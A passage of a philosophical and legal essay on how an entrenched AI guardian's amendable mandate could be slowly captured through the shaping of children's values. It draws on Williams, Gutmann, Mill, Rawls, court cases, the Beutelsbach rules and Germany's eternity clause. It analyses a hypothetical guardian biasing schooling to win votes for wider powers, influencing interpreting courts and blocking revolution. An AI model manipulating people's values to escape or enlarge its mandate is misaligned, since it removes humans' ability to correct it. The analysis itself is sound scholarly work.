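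Leaving the future open would not stop slow capture, though. Suppose people grow up so open-minded that each year 1 in 100 adults on each side switches to the other. A shaper who wins 85% of every cohort now needs about 48 years to lift the ban instead of 38. Without a shaper, if 70% of each cohort supports the amendment on coming of age, support levels off at about 62% and the amendment never passes. Random changes of mind pull support towards an even split, and an energetic shaper can overcome that pull where an ordinary majority may not. Changes of mind that followed good arguments might work better, but only if the good arguments were on the right side.

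### Whether the value would survive disclosure

Someone could tell voters how their values were formed and see how they respond. The voters would then examine their own minds, so no official would have to do it for them.

The idea comes from critical theory, a tradition of social criticism that began in Frankfurt. Critical theorists look for beliefs that people hold only because others have power over them. Jürgen Habermas, the tradition's leading figure in recent decades, argued that a sound belief is one that people could have accepted in a discussion free of improper power. As the philosopher Raymond Geuss paraphrased him, a true statement is one that everyone would agree on after discussing all of human experience, freely and for as long as it took.

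In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams doubted that anyone could say in advance which kinds of power are improper. A good argument has power over people too, and "much successful education, after all, is a benign form of seduction." A belief is not discredited merely because someone used power to cause it. People forced to attend school learn a great deal that they are right to believe. So Williams proposed the more modest test of whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it.

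He described how this might happen in a society where one group has more power than another. The weaker group believes that the arrangement is just. Its members then notice that they believe this only because people from the stronger group taught them to. They see that these teachers have the authority to teach it only if the arrangement really is just, so that authority can't be used to show that it is. They also see that there are good explanations of why the teachers would believe and teach it even if it were false. The teaching then gives them no reason to accept it. A mathematics lesson would pass the same test, because mathematics teachers have no obvious motive to teach falsehoods and their pupils also learn how to find out for themselves.

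This argument applies almost perfectly to an AI guardian. The guardian judges everything by its mandate, so it would teach children to value the mandate whether or not the mandate was any good. Pupils who understood this would learn nothing about the merits of a ban from the guardian's praise. The argument is weaker against a human faction, because its members may have thought about the ban before taking a side and could have concluded otherwise.

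But losing a reason to support the ban does not give voters a reason to oppose it. Once the story that justified Williams's hierarchy is discredited, all that remains is one group's power over another, which he thinks is plainly unjust. A dangerous technology, however, may still be dangerous after the guardian's lessons about it are discredited. The voters would have to reconsider the ban, and some would probably support it again.

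In the worked example, this could change the outcome. Suppose a faction has raised each cohort's support for lifting the ban from 70% to 85%. In year 40, when 68.3% of adults want it lifted, someone publishes the faction's records and the country votes again. The faction's converts make up 10% of all adults. If more than one in six of them change their minds, support falls below two thirds and the ban stays. By year 60, the amendment would pass even if every convert changed sides, because 70% of each cohort would have wanted it anyway. If that baseline were 60% instead, the amendment would fail in year 60 if about three quarters of the converts changed sides.

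The faction had converted 15 of every 85 young supporters, but no supporter would know whether she was one of the 15. Williams's argument is strongest when a person holds a belief only because of someone else's power and the belief serves the interests of whoever has that power. A supporter who learns that there is about a one in six chance that this is true of her has reason to reconsider her belief, but little reason to give it up.

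Yudkowsky, who had earlier imagined the Sysop, had already taken the hypothetical approach much further. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It should act only where their wishes would then agree. If someone picks box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, he wants box B in this sense. Yudkowsky intended this as a goal for an AI, though turning it into one that a machine could follow is a separate problem. It can also serve as a check on a vote. An amendment would fail if people would drop it once they knew how they had come to favour it.

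Yudkowsky's proposal is more demanding than Williams's test because it requires imagining away people's haste and ignorance on every subject, not only about their upbringing. Williams wanted people to work through the questions themselves, whereas Yudkowsky would have an AI predict what they would conclude. In the search case, the AI best placed to make that prediction is the guardian, whose goals favor the searches. If people would still disagree after that reflection, the proposal would give the AI no instruction, but the guardian would still have to choose whether to search homes.

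The result also depends on whose wishes the AI extrapolates from. If it uses the founders' wishes, their grandchildren are bound by what the dead would have thought on reflection, which Jefferson would also have opposed. If it uses the wishes of the voters of year 40, it starts from the values the shaper instilled in them.

### Voters who approve of their own upbringing

Suppose the guardian's schools taught that searches are reassuring, and that a good guardian looks after children's values as it looks after their teeth. At 40, a voter who attended these schools reads the full record of what the guardian did and why. She is grateful and votes for the searches again.

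Christman anticipated this problem. The philosopher Robert Young had suggested that people are autonomous if they still identify with their desires after learning where the desires came from. In a footnote, Christman replied that conditioning could be severe enough to determine that response too. He made a similar objection to theories that define autonomy as having a well-integrated character, since someone could manipulate a person's entire life in a coherent way. According to a review of *The Politics of Persons* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he later held that people are autonomous if sustained reflection on their way of life does not alienate them from it. The grateful voter feels no such alienation, so this account may face the same problem.

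Williams conceded that if people judge their upbringing by the beliefs they now have, they will approve of almost any upbringing, except in some cases of extreme incoherence. Telling people how their values were shaped would therefore expose only careless shapers. The faction in the worked example needs to keep only five in six of its converts in year 40, and a few lessons teaching them to be grateful for their upbringing might well achieve that.

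The obvious reply is that people should examine the standards by which they judge their upbringing, as well as the upbringing itself. Critics have long warned that this leads to a regress. If a desire counts as someone's own only when they endorse it by a higher standard, then they must endorse that standard by a still higher one, and so on without end.

Christman tried to stop the regress by requiring certain abilities rather than approval, such as being sane, sober and able to follow an argument against one's own opinion. This works because a person can have these abilities without endorsing them. But somebody has to choose the list of abilities and decide who has them, which revives the worry about an examiner, though a short and undemanding list would be harder to abuse. The larger problem is that the grateful voter may have every ability on the list, since the guardian didn't need to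 impair her reasoning to make her like searches.

Williams offered a different answer. People begin with the beliefs they have and gradually criticise them, and no belief is permanently exempt. This creates no regress, because a standard can be tested against others at the same level. Our voter may also have learned that nobody should judge their own case, which conflicts with trusting the guardian's decision that its own influence was benign. She can give up either belief or reconcile them, and then look for the next conflict.

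She could also ask whether she would be grateful if the guardian had used the same methods to quietly raise a generation to fear searches. If not, she approves of the method only because she likes the result, and the result is what is in dispute. This exercise is useful, but if failing it made consent void, many devout parents' consent would be void too. They are glad that they grew up in their faith and would be appalled to have grown up in another, yet nobody proposes to take away their votes.

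The regress has an answer, because people's criticism of their values ends when they find no more conflicts among their beliefs. But a shaper who controlled everything they learned could have removed those conflicts in advance, so the values the shaper instilled could survive the criticism. Failing a disclosure test, in which voters learn how they came to want an amendment, is therefore much stronger evidence than passing one. If voters then abandon the amendment, their earlier consent probably counted for little, but if they stand by it, their values may be their own or the shaper may have removed the conflicts that would have changed their minds.

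Williams remarked that such questioning often begins with an influence from outside a previously rather closed society. If a guardian rules everyone, there is no outside society to provide that influence, so it would have to come from people under the guardian's rule who taught the children something else. Growing up among teachers who disagree gives a voter conflicting standards to test against one another, which a voter who learned everything from the guardian may lack.

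## The view that no upbringing is neutral, so control over it must be divided

People who hold this view argue that somebody shapes every generation, so they have given up looking for a pure way of forming values. They would test the institutions that do the shaping, by asking whether children have rival sources of ideas, whether families can leave a school they dislike, and whether the people in charge may silence those who disagree with them. A society doesn't have to examine anyone's mind to arrange for children to hear teachers who disagree with one another.

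On this view, the vote for home searches is suspect if the guardian ran every school for 40 years and nobody else could teach the children anything different. The voters' gratitude makes no difference. An investigator could establish the facts about the schooling from public records, such as those showing who owned the schools and which teachers lost their jobs.

### Mill and Gutmann on who should educate

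John Stuart Mill wanted the state to make parents educate their children, but he didn't want it to run the schools. In the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he called a general state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another." He argued that it would mould them to suit whoever dominated the government, whether that was a monarch, priests, aristocrats or the majority of the existing generation. He thought state schools should exist, if at all, only as "one among many competing experiments".

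To enforce the duty, Mill proposed yearly public examinations, with a moderate fine for a father whose child could not read. He saw that examiners might use them to shape children's opinions, so he confined the examinations to facts. On religion and politics, examiners could ask who held an opinion and on what grounds, but not whether it was true. Even a guardian could give such an exam, asking pupils for the best case on each side of the ban. But somebody has to decide which topics are disputed, and a guardian might well classify the dangers of the banned technology as settled science.

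Mill expected parents to keep raising their children as churchmen or dissenters, but better informed ones. Under his scheme, a child may still have only one source of ideas, even though society as a whole has many.

The political philosopher Amy Gutmann defends an ideal she calls conscious social reproduction in her book *Democratic Education* (1987) and her article *Democracy & Democratic Education* (1993). Under this ideal, citizens decide together how to educate the people who will replace them, and they must prepare those people to make the same decision in turn. She distinguishes reproducing a society from replicating it, since the next generation may want to change a great deal.

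Her ideal limits what citizens may decide in two ways. Non-repression forbids the state, or any group within it, to use education to restrict rational deliberation about different ways of life and kinds of society. It also obliges the state to teach children how to deliberate. Non-discrimination extends this to all educable children, so that none misses out on the education a citizen needs. *Republican Citizenship* (1988), a law review essay on the book, describes repressive policies as those that stifle children's critical faculties and so keep them from taking part as adults.

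Gutmann acknowledges that this is not neutral. She thinks schools should teach truthfulness, nonviolence and toleration, which will turn children away from some ways of life. She divides authority among parents, teachers and public officials, and rejects exclusive claims to it by any of them or by "self-appointed vanguards". She argues that selling off the schools would not remove the government's responsibility, just as a city that hires a private police force is still responsible for public safety.

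The closest thing to a guardian in Gutmann's article is Imperial China, where the central state supported schools and set the examinations for public office for thirteen centuries. At its best, the system let many talented people rise. Gutmann still objects that the state had taken over decisions that belonged to citizens, and she could object to a guardian with excellent schools for the same reason. Jefferson's university would probably also fail her test, because its Board restricted the political principles that professors could teach.

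### Indoctrination in the Strasbourg court

The European Court of Human Rights applied similar ideas in *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark* (1976), after three Danish couples objected to compulsory sex education in state schools. The couples relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires a state that runs schools to respect parents' religious and philosophical convictions. The court held that parents can't veto every lesson that touches on their convictions, because most subjects do so to some extent and schools could hardly function if parents had that power. But the state must convey knowledge "in an objective, critical and pluralistic manner" and may not aim to indoctrinate.

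The judges read the Danish law, the ministry's orders and the official teaching guide, and considered the problem behind the law, unwanted pregnancy. Experts had estimated about 15,000 illegal abortions a year in a country with some 70,000 births. The lessons warned pupils about these problems but did not advocate any particular sexual behaviour. Children could already learn about sex from several other sources, parents remained free to guide them, and the state paid 85% of private schools' running costs. Denmark won. At an earlier stage, the European Commission of Human Rights had split seven to seven, and its president had cast the deciding vote for Denmark.

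Norway lost a similar case three decades later. In 1997 it began to replace its classes on Christianity with a compulsory subject covering Christianity, other religions and philosophy, and allowed pupils to skip only parts of it. Humanist parents wanted a full exemption. In *Folgerø and Others v. Norway* (2007), the judges accepted that about half the curriculum could concern Christianity, given the country's history, but they objected to how differently the subject treated Christianity and other religions. The law required teachers to start from the aim of giving pupils a Christian and moral upbringing. Pupils were to learn the fundamentals of the Christian faith but only study the main features of Islam, and they might say prayers or learn the Ten Commandments by heart.

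Partial exemption did not solve this problem. Parents needed lesson plans in advance, which teachers struggled to provide, and had to give reasons that could expose their private beliefs. A school might then let the child watch a prayer instead of joining in. Norway also paid 85% of the cost of private schools, but this time the European Court of Human Rights held that their existence did not excuse the state from keeping its own schools pluralistic. According to *NORWAY*, a case summary by the children's rights group CRIN, another group of parents won a case against the same school subject before the UN Human Rights Committee, and the families were still fighting for better lessons afterwards.

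A guardian would lose for the same reasons Norway did if its school law told teachers to raise children to support the mandate, or if pupils studied the case for the ban thoroughly but the case against it only in outline. It would also have trouble under the Danish ruling if it had left children no other sources.

In both cases, though, the judges assessed official texts and set aside what happened in particular classrooms. A guardian might hold each cohort's support at 66% instead of 70% through the tone in which it answers pupils' questions, even if the curriculum is impeccable. Parents bring these complaints, and after 40 years most parents would have attended the guardian's schools themselves and might see nothing to complain about.

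### Private schools and flag salutes

The main questions in the American cases are whether families may leave public schools and whether pupils may refuse to take part. In 1922 Oregon's voters passed an initiative requiring most children between 8 and 16 to attend public schools. A Catholic order and a military academy sued. Oregon's lawyers made a serious argument that teaching children of all faiths together would reduce religious suspicion, and they warned that communists might otherwise open their own schools. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that no state has a general power to "standardize its children" by requiring that only public teachers teach them.

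The justices judged the law by what it would do to the other schools, so they needed no evidence about what public schools taught. By the same reasoning, a guardian that closed its rivals would lose even if nobody could prove that its lessons were biased. Popular support would not help its case either, because the law that the justices struck down had been passed by Oregon's voters.

But nobody in the case disputed that a state may inspect every school, require studies essential to good citizenship and forbid teaching "manifestly inimical to the public welfare". A guardian with those powers could leave every private school open and still make them all teach the same thing about the ban.

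West Virginia went further in the 1940s and expelled Jehovah's Witness children for refusing to salute the flag, which they regarded as an image that the Bible forbids them to bow to. Their parents risked a fine of up to $50 and 30 days in jail. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the justices overruled their own decision from three years earlier and wrote that "no official, high or petty, can prescribe what shall be orthodox" in politics, religion or other matters of opinion. They also predicted that if schools impose a creed, every party will have to fight for control of the schools or try to weaken them. An amendment channel would give the parties more reason to fight, since whoever controlled the schools could eventually decide what the mandate permits.

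The decisive fact in *Barnette* was that pupils were punished for refusing to salute the flag. The U.S. Supreme Court left officials free to encourage national unity by persuasion and example. It contrasted the compulsory salute with teaching history and civics, a "slow and easily neglected route to aroused loyalties" which it considered proper. A guardian could take that route for 40 years, punish nobody and let any child sit out the songs about the ban. *Barnette* would protect pupils from having to feign agreement, but it offers very little protection against a guardian cultivating their sincere consent.

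### The Beutelsbach rules

German teachers have rules that cover more of the lesson itself. In the 1970s, West Germany's political camps fought over civics teaching, and many educators feared that some states would teach a left-wing version of the subject and others a conservative one. Experts from both sides met in Beutelsbach in 1976. Hans-Georg Wehling, who took the minutes, wrote down three principles that nobody there seemed to dispute. The meeting had no mandate to reach an agreement, and he put a question mark in the title of his 1977 account, which the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) has reprinted. Reinhardt (2016), in *The Beutelsbach Consensus*, reports that German civics teachers now generally accept the principles.

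The first is a ban on overwhelming pupils. Teachers may not catch pupils off guard, by any means, to pass on desirable opinions and so hinder them from forming their own judgement. Applying the ban requires looking at how a teacher teaches. A teacher can break it without punishing anyone, so it covers methods that *Barnette* does not prohibit. A guardian would break it by teaching six-year-olds to associate searches with safety before they could ask why anyone might object.

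The next principle is that whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics must also appear controversial in class. An observer can check this by comparing the lesson with the debate outside. According to Reinhardt, a teacher need only moderate if the class is divided. If everyone agrees, she must bring in other points of view, and sometimes make a forceful statement of her own. Under a guardian, if all the children in a class liked searches, the teacher would have a reason to argue against searches.

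This principle depends on a debate outside schools. If a guardian had shaped two generations successfully, scholars and politicians would mostly agree about searches, and teachers would have no live controversy to present. The rule would therefore offer the least protection where slow capture had gone furthest. Schools could partly make up for this by teaching old disputes, such as the arguments people had when the founders wrote the mandate.

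Pupils must also learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests, and to look for ways to influence the situation in light of those interests. Under this principle, a guardian would have to teach children how to amend its mandate, and an inspector would check what pupils can do. Many educators later worried that the principle encouraged selfishness, and Reinhardt says that a version mentioning shared responsibility for society as a whole has replaced it. The new version is sensible in an ordinary school, but a guardian could use it to tell pupils that responsible people don't try to amend the mandate.

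Wehling also recorded agreement that the political opposition should be able to live with the civics curriculum. He mentioned the idea of requiring a two-thirds parliamentary majority, as for a constitutional amendment, but conceded that this might seem excessive. It seems less excessive when a shaper who wins 85% of each cohort can amend the mandate in 38 years. But under that rule, a biased curriculum, once adopted, would be as hard to remove as the ban.

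### What if the voters want one school system?

The amenders might sincerely vote to close the rival schools, as Oregon's voters did. People who think sincere consent is enough would have to let them. Gutmann would not, because she thinks a majority may not use education to stifle later deliberation. Her view therefore needs at least one rule that an ordinary vote can't remove, and Waldron would object that the founders are again deciding for the living. The best answer is that this rule leaves the ban and the rest of the mandate open to change, and limits today's voters so that the next generation, which has an equal claim to decide, can change them too. Someone must still interpret the rule, and that should not be the guardian.

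It is also unclear how to treat votes cast after the schools have failed the test. In the worked example, a guardian controls all schooling for 40 years before rival schools open, and people who came of age in that period then make up two thirds of the electorate. The older voters die first, so the guardian's former pupils remain a majority for another 30 years, even if every new voter has had a plural education. Voiding their votes would block all amendments for a generation, which would suit a guardian devoted to its mandate. It seems better to suspend only the changes that enlarge the guardian's powers, and to hold a new vote on them once its critics have had time to teach and campaign.

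### Many schools with one supplier

A city might have Catholic, socialist and military schools that all buy their lessons and AI tutors from the same company. Suppose five schools each have a one in two chance of leaving out the best argument for lifting the ban. The chance that all five leave it out is 1 in 32 if they choose their material independently, but 1 in 2 if they share a supplier. Families could still switch schools, so *Pierce* would not help them.

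Defenders of divided control can respond by counting independent sources instead of schools. Wehling suggested that pupils might use several textbooks side by side. This is better than giving each school its own book because every child sees the disagreement. The books would need different authors, and authors who relied on AI to write them would need to use different AI systems.

A guardian adds a further difficulty because it has power over all the suppliers. Publishers who could legally criticise the mandate might still hold back to avoid provoking the guardian that enforces it. Most people who hold this view would want to keep the guardian out of schools and media altogether, but they would then have to check that it had stayed out.

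### A patient faction in a plural system

Suppose 60% of each cohort reaches adulthood in favour of lifting the ban, so the amendment never gets the two-thirds support it needs. A faction then opens schools that attract 30% of all children, and 85% of its pupils end up in favour, while the share at other schools stays at 60%. Support among new voters rises to 67.5%, and the amendment passes after about 58 years. The faction achieves this while teaching fewer than a third of the children, leaving every family free to withdraw, and silencing no one.

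If an opposing faction had taught another 30% of children, and only 35% of its pupils had favoured lifting the ban, overall support would have stayed at 60%. Divided control lets the opponents organise but doesn't guarantee that they will, since they may be poorer or lose interest after a decade or two.

Successful reform movements usually persuade the young while their rivals are free to answer. If a movement does this and its own schools teach the opposing case fairly, people who hold this view would count the result as legitimate value change. Divided control therefore does not always prevent slow capture by a faction, and sometimes makes the same result legitimate.

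A guardian can't defend itself in this way, because it enforces the rules under which the rivals compete and will remain after they have all given up.

### Drift without a shaper

The economist Robin Hanson has argued in a series of essays that culture can go badly wrong even when nobody steers it. He thinks cultures stay healthy through something like natural selection, which needs many different cultures, strong pressure against failing ones, surroundings that change slowly, and little random change within each culture. He believes the modern world has weakened all four conditions. Much of it has merged into a single culture, few societies now die of war or famine, technology changes quickly, and people admire activists who overturn old norms. His main evidence is that birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries.

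If Hanson is right, dividing control over upbringing stops anyone from capturing the next generation's values but does not stop the whole generation's values from drifting in a harmful direction. The baseline also looks like a poor standard. A guardian could even cite Hanson's argument as a reason to shape the values of the people who will amend it.

It would be a bad reason, because Hanson's diagnosis is partly that the world has too few independent cultures, and a guardian that guided everyone would leave even fewer. Also, what helps a culture spread is not always good. Conquest has spread many cultures, and people who choose to have fewer children may be living as they wish.

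Still, this view contains a conflict between children's freedom and cultural diversity. The most distinctive communities, such as the Amish, often stay distinctive by limiting what their children learn about other ways of life. Enforcing non-repression in every school would give each child more freedom but would probably leave fewer deeply different cultures. Under Gutmann's principles, the child's freedom comes first, but someone worried about drift might prefer to leave the Amish alone.

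Defenders can also say that their view is about who has the authority to decide, and that people with authority sometimes decide badly. They can normally correct a mistake at a later vote, but there may be no later vote if the ban covers a technology that could severely harm everyone. A generation with many honest teachers, free to leave any school and to argue with anyone, could still lift the ban and be ruined as a result, even though anyone inspecting only its upbringing would have found nothing wrong.

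## The view that the change itself should be judged

Some people judge an amendment mainly by what it would do, because even a well-educated generation can vote for a change that would ruin it. They would block a catastrophic change even if every voter had come to support it through an admirable process.

People who hold this view are less troubled by shaped consent when the change is good. In the 1830s the American Anti-Slavery Society published a monthly magazine for children, *The Slave's Friend*, in the hope of raising abolitionists. Many of its readers were in their thirties when the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. Some of them may have supported it only because of stories they had read at eight, and hardly anyone would think the amendment less valid for that.

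People who hold this view would judge the vote on home searches by what the guardian could do with the power and whether anyone could take it back. They would treat the 40 years of schooling mainly as evidence that the arguments for searches were weak, since a guardian with good arguments probably wouldn't have needed to start by teaching six-year-olds.

### Moral facts and irreversible mistakes

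This view comes most naturally to people who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a child who learns by rote that slavery is wrong has learned something true, just as a child who learns the times tables by rote has. If there are no such truths, it is harder to say what makes an amendment the right one. "Right" may mean only that people today approve of it, in which case judging amendments by their content gives people today a veto over their grandchildren. Some would accept that veto, because a person who cares about preventing torture may want it prevented in 200 years even if people no longer mind it by then.

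But moral facts don't help much in running a guardian unless somebody can recognise them. Officials who struck down an amendment as wrong would be relying on their own beliefs, which also came from an upbringing. The voters they overruled might believe in moral facts just as firmly.

The view also appeals to people who fear irreversible mistakes. Suppose a banned technology would make everyone's life a tenth better if it is safe and kill everyone if it isn't. If dying means losing the whole value of a life, lifting the ban is a bad bet unless the chance of disaster is below 1 in 11, or about 9%, regardless of how the voters came to favour lifting it.

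The same calculation also counts against a permanent ban. If 30 years of research would show whether the technology is safe, people who wait lose 30 years of a modest benefit, and can enjoy it from then on if it is safe. Under a ban that nobody can ever lift, they lose the benefit forever, even if the research finds no danger. Unless no research could rule out the danger, the fear of irreversible mistakes is a good argument for delay but a poor one for an unamendable rule, because such a rule is itself irreversible.

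### Germany's eternity clause

Judging every amendment on its merits would require an official with a veto, and a shaper could capture that official. Most people who hold this view would rather make the judgement once, in advance, and write it into the mandate as a rule that no vote can remove. Such rules are now common in national constitutions. *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (Roznai, 2017) reports that 17% of constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944 contained unamendable provisions. The share rose to 27% for those adopted between 1945 and 1988, and to 53% between 1989 and 2013.

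The best-known example is in Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949. Parliament can change most of it with two thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states. Article 79(3), often called the eternity clause, rules out any amendment that affects the country's division into states, their basic role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable, acknowledges human rights and binds every branch of government to the basic rights that follow. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state in which all state authority comes from the people and the government must obey the law. The clause does not list Articles 2 to 19, which contain most individual rights. It protects principles rather than wording, so parliament was able to add a right of resistance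 to Article 20.

The 61 men and four women who began work on Germany's Basic Law in Bonn in 1948 had the end of the Weimar Republic in mind, and wanted to make sure that nobody could create a dictatorship legally again. On 23 March 1933 the Reichstag had passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, well over the two thirds it needed. *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, by the jurist Hans Schneider (1953), explains that the act allowed Hitler's government to make laws for four years without parliament, subject to a few reservations. According to Das Parlament, the German parliament's newspaper, this act and the Reichstag Fire Decree in effect abolished the Weimar constitution after only 14 years.

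An eternity clause probably would not have stopped Hitler. The police had already arrested many of the communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and armed Nazis stood in the chamber during the vote. But the clause would have made the Enabling Act plainly illegal, which might have mattered to judges and civil servants who obeyed it because it looked lawful. The clause would also forbid a dictatorship that voters had been raised to want, since it applies regardless of why people support an amendment.

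### Why a guardian's fixed rules would be harder to escape

Roznai argues that an amendment can be unconstitutional, which seems paradoxical because the purpose of an amendment is to change the constitution. In Roznai's view, the people who make a constitution delegate the power to amend it, and whoever holds that power is a trustee who may alter the constitution but not destroy it. Roznai concludes that some limits apply even if they are unwritten, as India's Supreme Court held in 1973. *The Implications of “Eternity Clauses”* (2017) also defends limits, on the ground that an unlimited power to amend may endanger the constitution.

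None of this binds the people, who in Roznai's theory can always make a new constitution. Under Article 146, the Basic Law itself lapses once the German people freely adopt another constitution. Ordinary political deadlock also passes. Americans now find it practically impossible to amend their constitution, but *The Constructive Unamendability of the U.S. Constitution* calls it virtually certain that amendment will become possible again if the constitution lasts long enough.

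A guardian would block these ways out. It obeys only the amendment channel and can put down any revolution, so nobody could change a rule that the channel can't amend for as long as the guardian lasts. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen thought that even a rule declared unamendable loses its validity once it stops being effective, but a guardian could keep it effective forever. Roznai quotes the French jurist Georges Vedel's remark that nobody can hand an unamendable provision to "a jailer who will guard its intangibility". An AI guardian would be that jailer, which makes the German clause a weaker precedent than it appears.

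### Teaching citizens to support just rules

The political philosopher John Rawls, whom Roznai lists among the defenders of implied limits on amendment, also described how fixed principles could last without someone forcing people to keep them. He wanted a just society to be stable "for the right reasons", meaning that citizens support its basic institutions because they think them just. He contrasted this with a truce, such as the one between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, which holds only while neither side can win. He expected people who grow up under just institutions to acquire a sense of justice, and he approved of schools helping by teaching children their constitutional rights and encouraging virtues such as toleration.

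A guardian that taught loyalty to its mandate would also want sincere support, so its schools might look much like Rawls's. Rawls required publicity, meaning that citizens could know how their institutions work and what justifies them, and still support them. A guardian with grateful pupils could meet this requirement. Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus distinguishes the two kinds of school better. A Catholic and an atheist may support religious freedom for their own reasons, and each would notice different problems if it began to fail. Pupils would have no such independent reasons if they valued the mandate only because the guardian had taught them to.

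The more basic difference is what the pupils become loyal to. Rawls's citizens can use their sense of justice to judge their institutions, so a good education would turn them into critics if the institutions became unjust. Someone raised to be loyal to the mandate itself has no standard for finding fault with it. An inspector could test for this by asking pupils what would have to be true for the mandate to deserve repeal.

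But Rawls permits this teaching only because the institutions are just, and a guardian devoted to its mandate would presumably think its own rules are just too. Still, Rawls had in mind a short list of basics, such as the vote and freedom of conscience, on which he thought reasonable people could agree. A ban on a class of technology rests on a judgement about risk on which reasonable people can disagree. So it would be hard to use Rawls's argument to justify raising children to support the ban, even if the ban is wise.

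### Rules that preserve their authors' mistakes

In 1861 Congress proposed the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred it from ever abolishing slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it. If it had been ratified and a guardian had enforced it, the children who read *The Slave's Friend* could not have got slavery abolished when they grew up, however many of them there were. Portugal's constitution of 1976 made the collective ownership of the means of production unamendable, but in 1989 its parliament removed that principle from the list of unamendable ones. Roznai disapproves of such manoeuvres, but a guardian would have prevented the change.

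Ammann, who judges value change by how far people direct it themselves, argues that blocking legitimate change is itself a harm, because whoever blocks it exercises arbitrary power over people and takes away some of their say in who they become. Ammann also borrows Mill's argument that people should protect their ability to change their minds because they have so often been wrong about what is valuable.

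Part of the harm would come before anyone proposed an amendment. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, which can happen when people spell out what they care about. For example, once a school relies on grades, teachers and pupils focus on what grades measure, gradually lose sight of curiosity or wisdom, and get worse at noticing what grades leave out. Ammann expects AI to strengthen the effect by pursuing the written standard more thoroughly. An AI that sorts job applications will reject everyone outside the firm's criteria, whereas a human reader might see an unusual candidate and realise the criteria were wrong.

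A mandate is a written standard of this kind. If it permanently forbids the guardian to search homes, people may watch for home searches and pay little attention to what the guardian infers from their shopping. Ammann accepts that writing values down is often useful and does not always narrow attention. But the usual remedy is to notice the gap and rewrite the standard, which is impossible if the mandate cannot be amended.

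This argument defends only legitimate changes, so it doesn't justify shaping future generations' values to capture the amendment process. But an unamendable rule blocks legitimate and illegitimate changes alike. People who adopt one have to believe that the changes it blocks will mostly be bad, or that one bad change would do far more damage than losing several good ones.

Richard Albert, in *America's Amoral Constitution*, describes the opposite arrangement. On his reading, Americans can amend anything in their constitution because the act of choosing matters, not the content of the choice. He considers this both the source of the constitution's legitimacy and the greatest threat to its liberal principles. Elsewhere he has proposed a compromise in which a founding principle would be immune from amendment for about a generation, after which a special majority could remove it by voting to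 do so twice, perhaps five years apart.

The second vote defends well against a passing panic, but it does nothing against slow capture. A shaper who wins 85% of each cohort has 66.7% support in year 38 and 70.8% in year 43, so the second vote is easier to win than the first. The protected generation is an odder safeguard. Albert wants it to give the founders' values time to become established, and he thinks five or ten years would be too short. But if the founders also ran the schools, they would be shapers themselves, and nobody could amend their rules until their pupils had grown up.

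### Fixing only the conditions for revision

Founders can reduce the risk of preserving mistakes by making very little permanent. Dixon and Landau's *Tiered Constitutional Design* defends constitutions in which most provisions are fairly easy to change and a few are much harder. A guardian's founders could leave the ban open to amendment and make permanent only what people need in order to reconsider it later, such as regular votes that the guardian must obey, freedom to criticise the mandate, and schools that the guardian doesn't control. Jefferson's living generation would then lose only the power to deprive the next generation of the same rights.

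Article 79(3) overlaps with this proposal but protects more. It protects popular sovereignty, without which later generations could not reconsider much, but it also protects the federal system, which Germans do not need in order to change their minds.

Founders can get the conditions wrong too. If the Americans of 1789 had permanently fixed who could vote, they would have left out nearly all women and everyone in slavery. A rule that can change in only one direction might avoid this. Egypt's constitution, for example, allows its provisions on re-electing the president and on freedom and equality to be amended only if the amendment brings more guarantees.

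Catastrophic amendments are a harder problem. Since dead people can't revise anything, the founders could fairly argue that a ban on a technology that might kill everyone is itself a condition for later revision. But a founder could use the same argument to make a farm policy permanent, because people deliberate badly when they are hungry. The list of such conditions stays short only if the founders restrict it to things whose loss would make a later vote impossible, not merely worse. Whether a given technology belongs on the list then depends on how dangerous it is, and researchers may judge that differently in 50 years, so it would probably be better to make the test permanent than to name the technology.

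### Who interprets the fixed rules

Someone still has to apply a fixed test, and Roznai observes that reinterpreting a constitution often changes it more than amending it does. Politicians have also got around fixed rules. South Africa's first constitution required two thirds of both houses, sitting together, to take the vote away from mixed-race citizens in the Cape. In the 1950s the government packed the Senate with its supporters until it had two thirds. In 2019 Egypt lengthened its president's term from four years to six and let him run for a third term in a row, despite the clause requiring such amendments to add guarantees. In the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Author Interview*, Roznai mentions joint work with Landau and Dixon on "doctrinal capture", in which powerful politicians misuse the doctrine of unamendability itself.

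These politicians knew what they were doing, but slow capture could weaken a fixed rule even if every judge were honest. Suppose the founders put the ban beyond any vote but let a human court decide, by simple majority, which technologies it covers. Judges join the court at 50, serve for 12 years, retire at evenly spaced intervals and share the opinions of their age group. The first judges whose values were shaped join in year 32. If the shaper wins 85% of each cohort, judges who want to interpret the ban so narrowly that it has no effect become a majority in about year 36, two years before an ordinary amendment would have passed. A shaper who wins only 60% could never get two thirds of the voters, but would have a majority on the court by about year 39.

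A rule that no vote can remove may therefore be easier to capture than one that two thirds of the voters can remove. Requiring a two-thirds vote of the judges to narrow the ban would stop the weaker shaper but only delay the stronger one until about year 40.

The wording of the rule would stay the same. If the mandate protected human dignity, as the Basic Law does, judges who grew up finding home searches reassuring might sincerely conclude that a search respects the dignity of the people it keeps safe.

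The founders could instead have a stored AI mind that had learned what they meant, like the one Finnveden and colleagues describe, interpret their words. Nobody could influence it by shaping children's values. But people also reinterpret old constitutions to repair them when they can't amend them, and founders who prevented this would preserve their misunderstandings along with their words. If the guardian interpreted the words itself, it would be deciding how far the limits on its own power extend.

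## What schools and media have done to a generation's values

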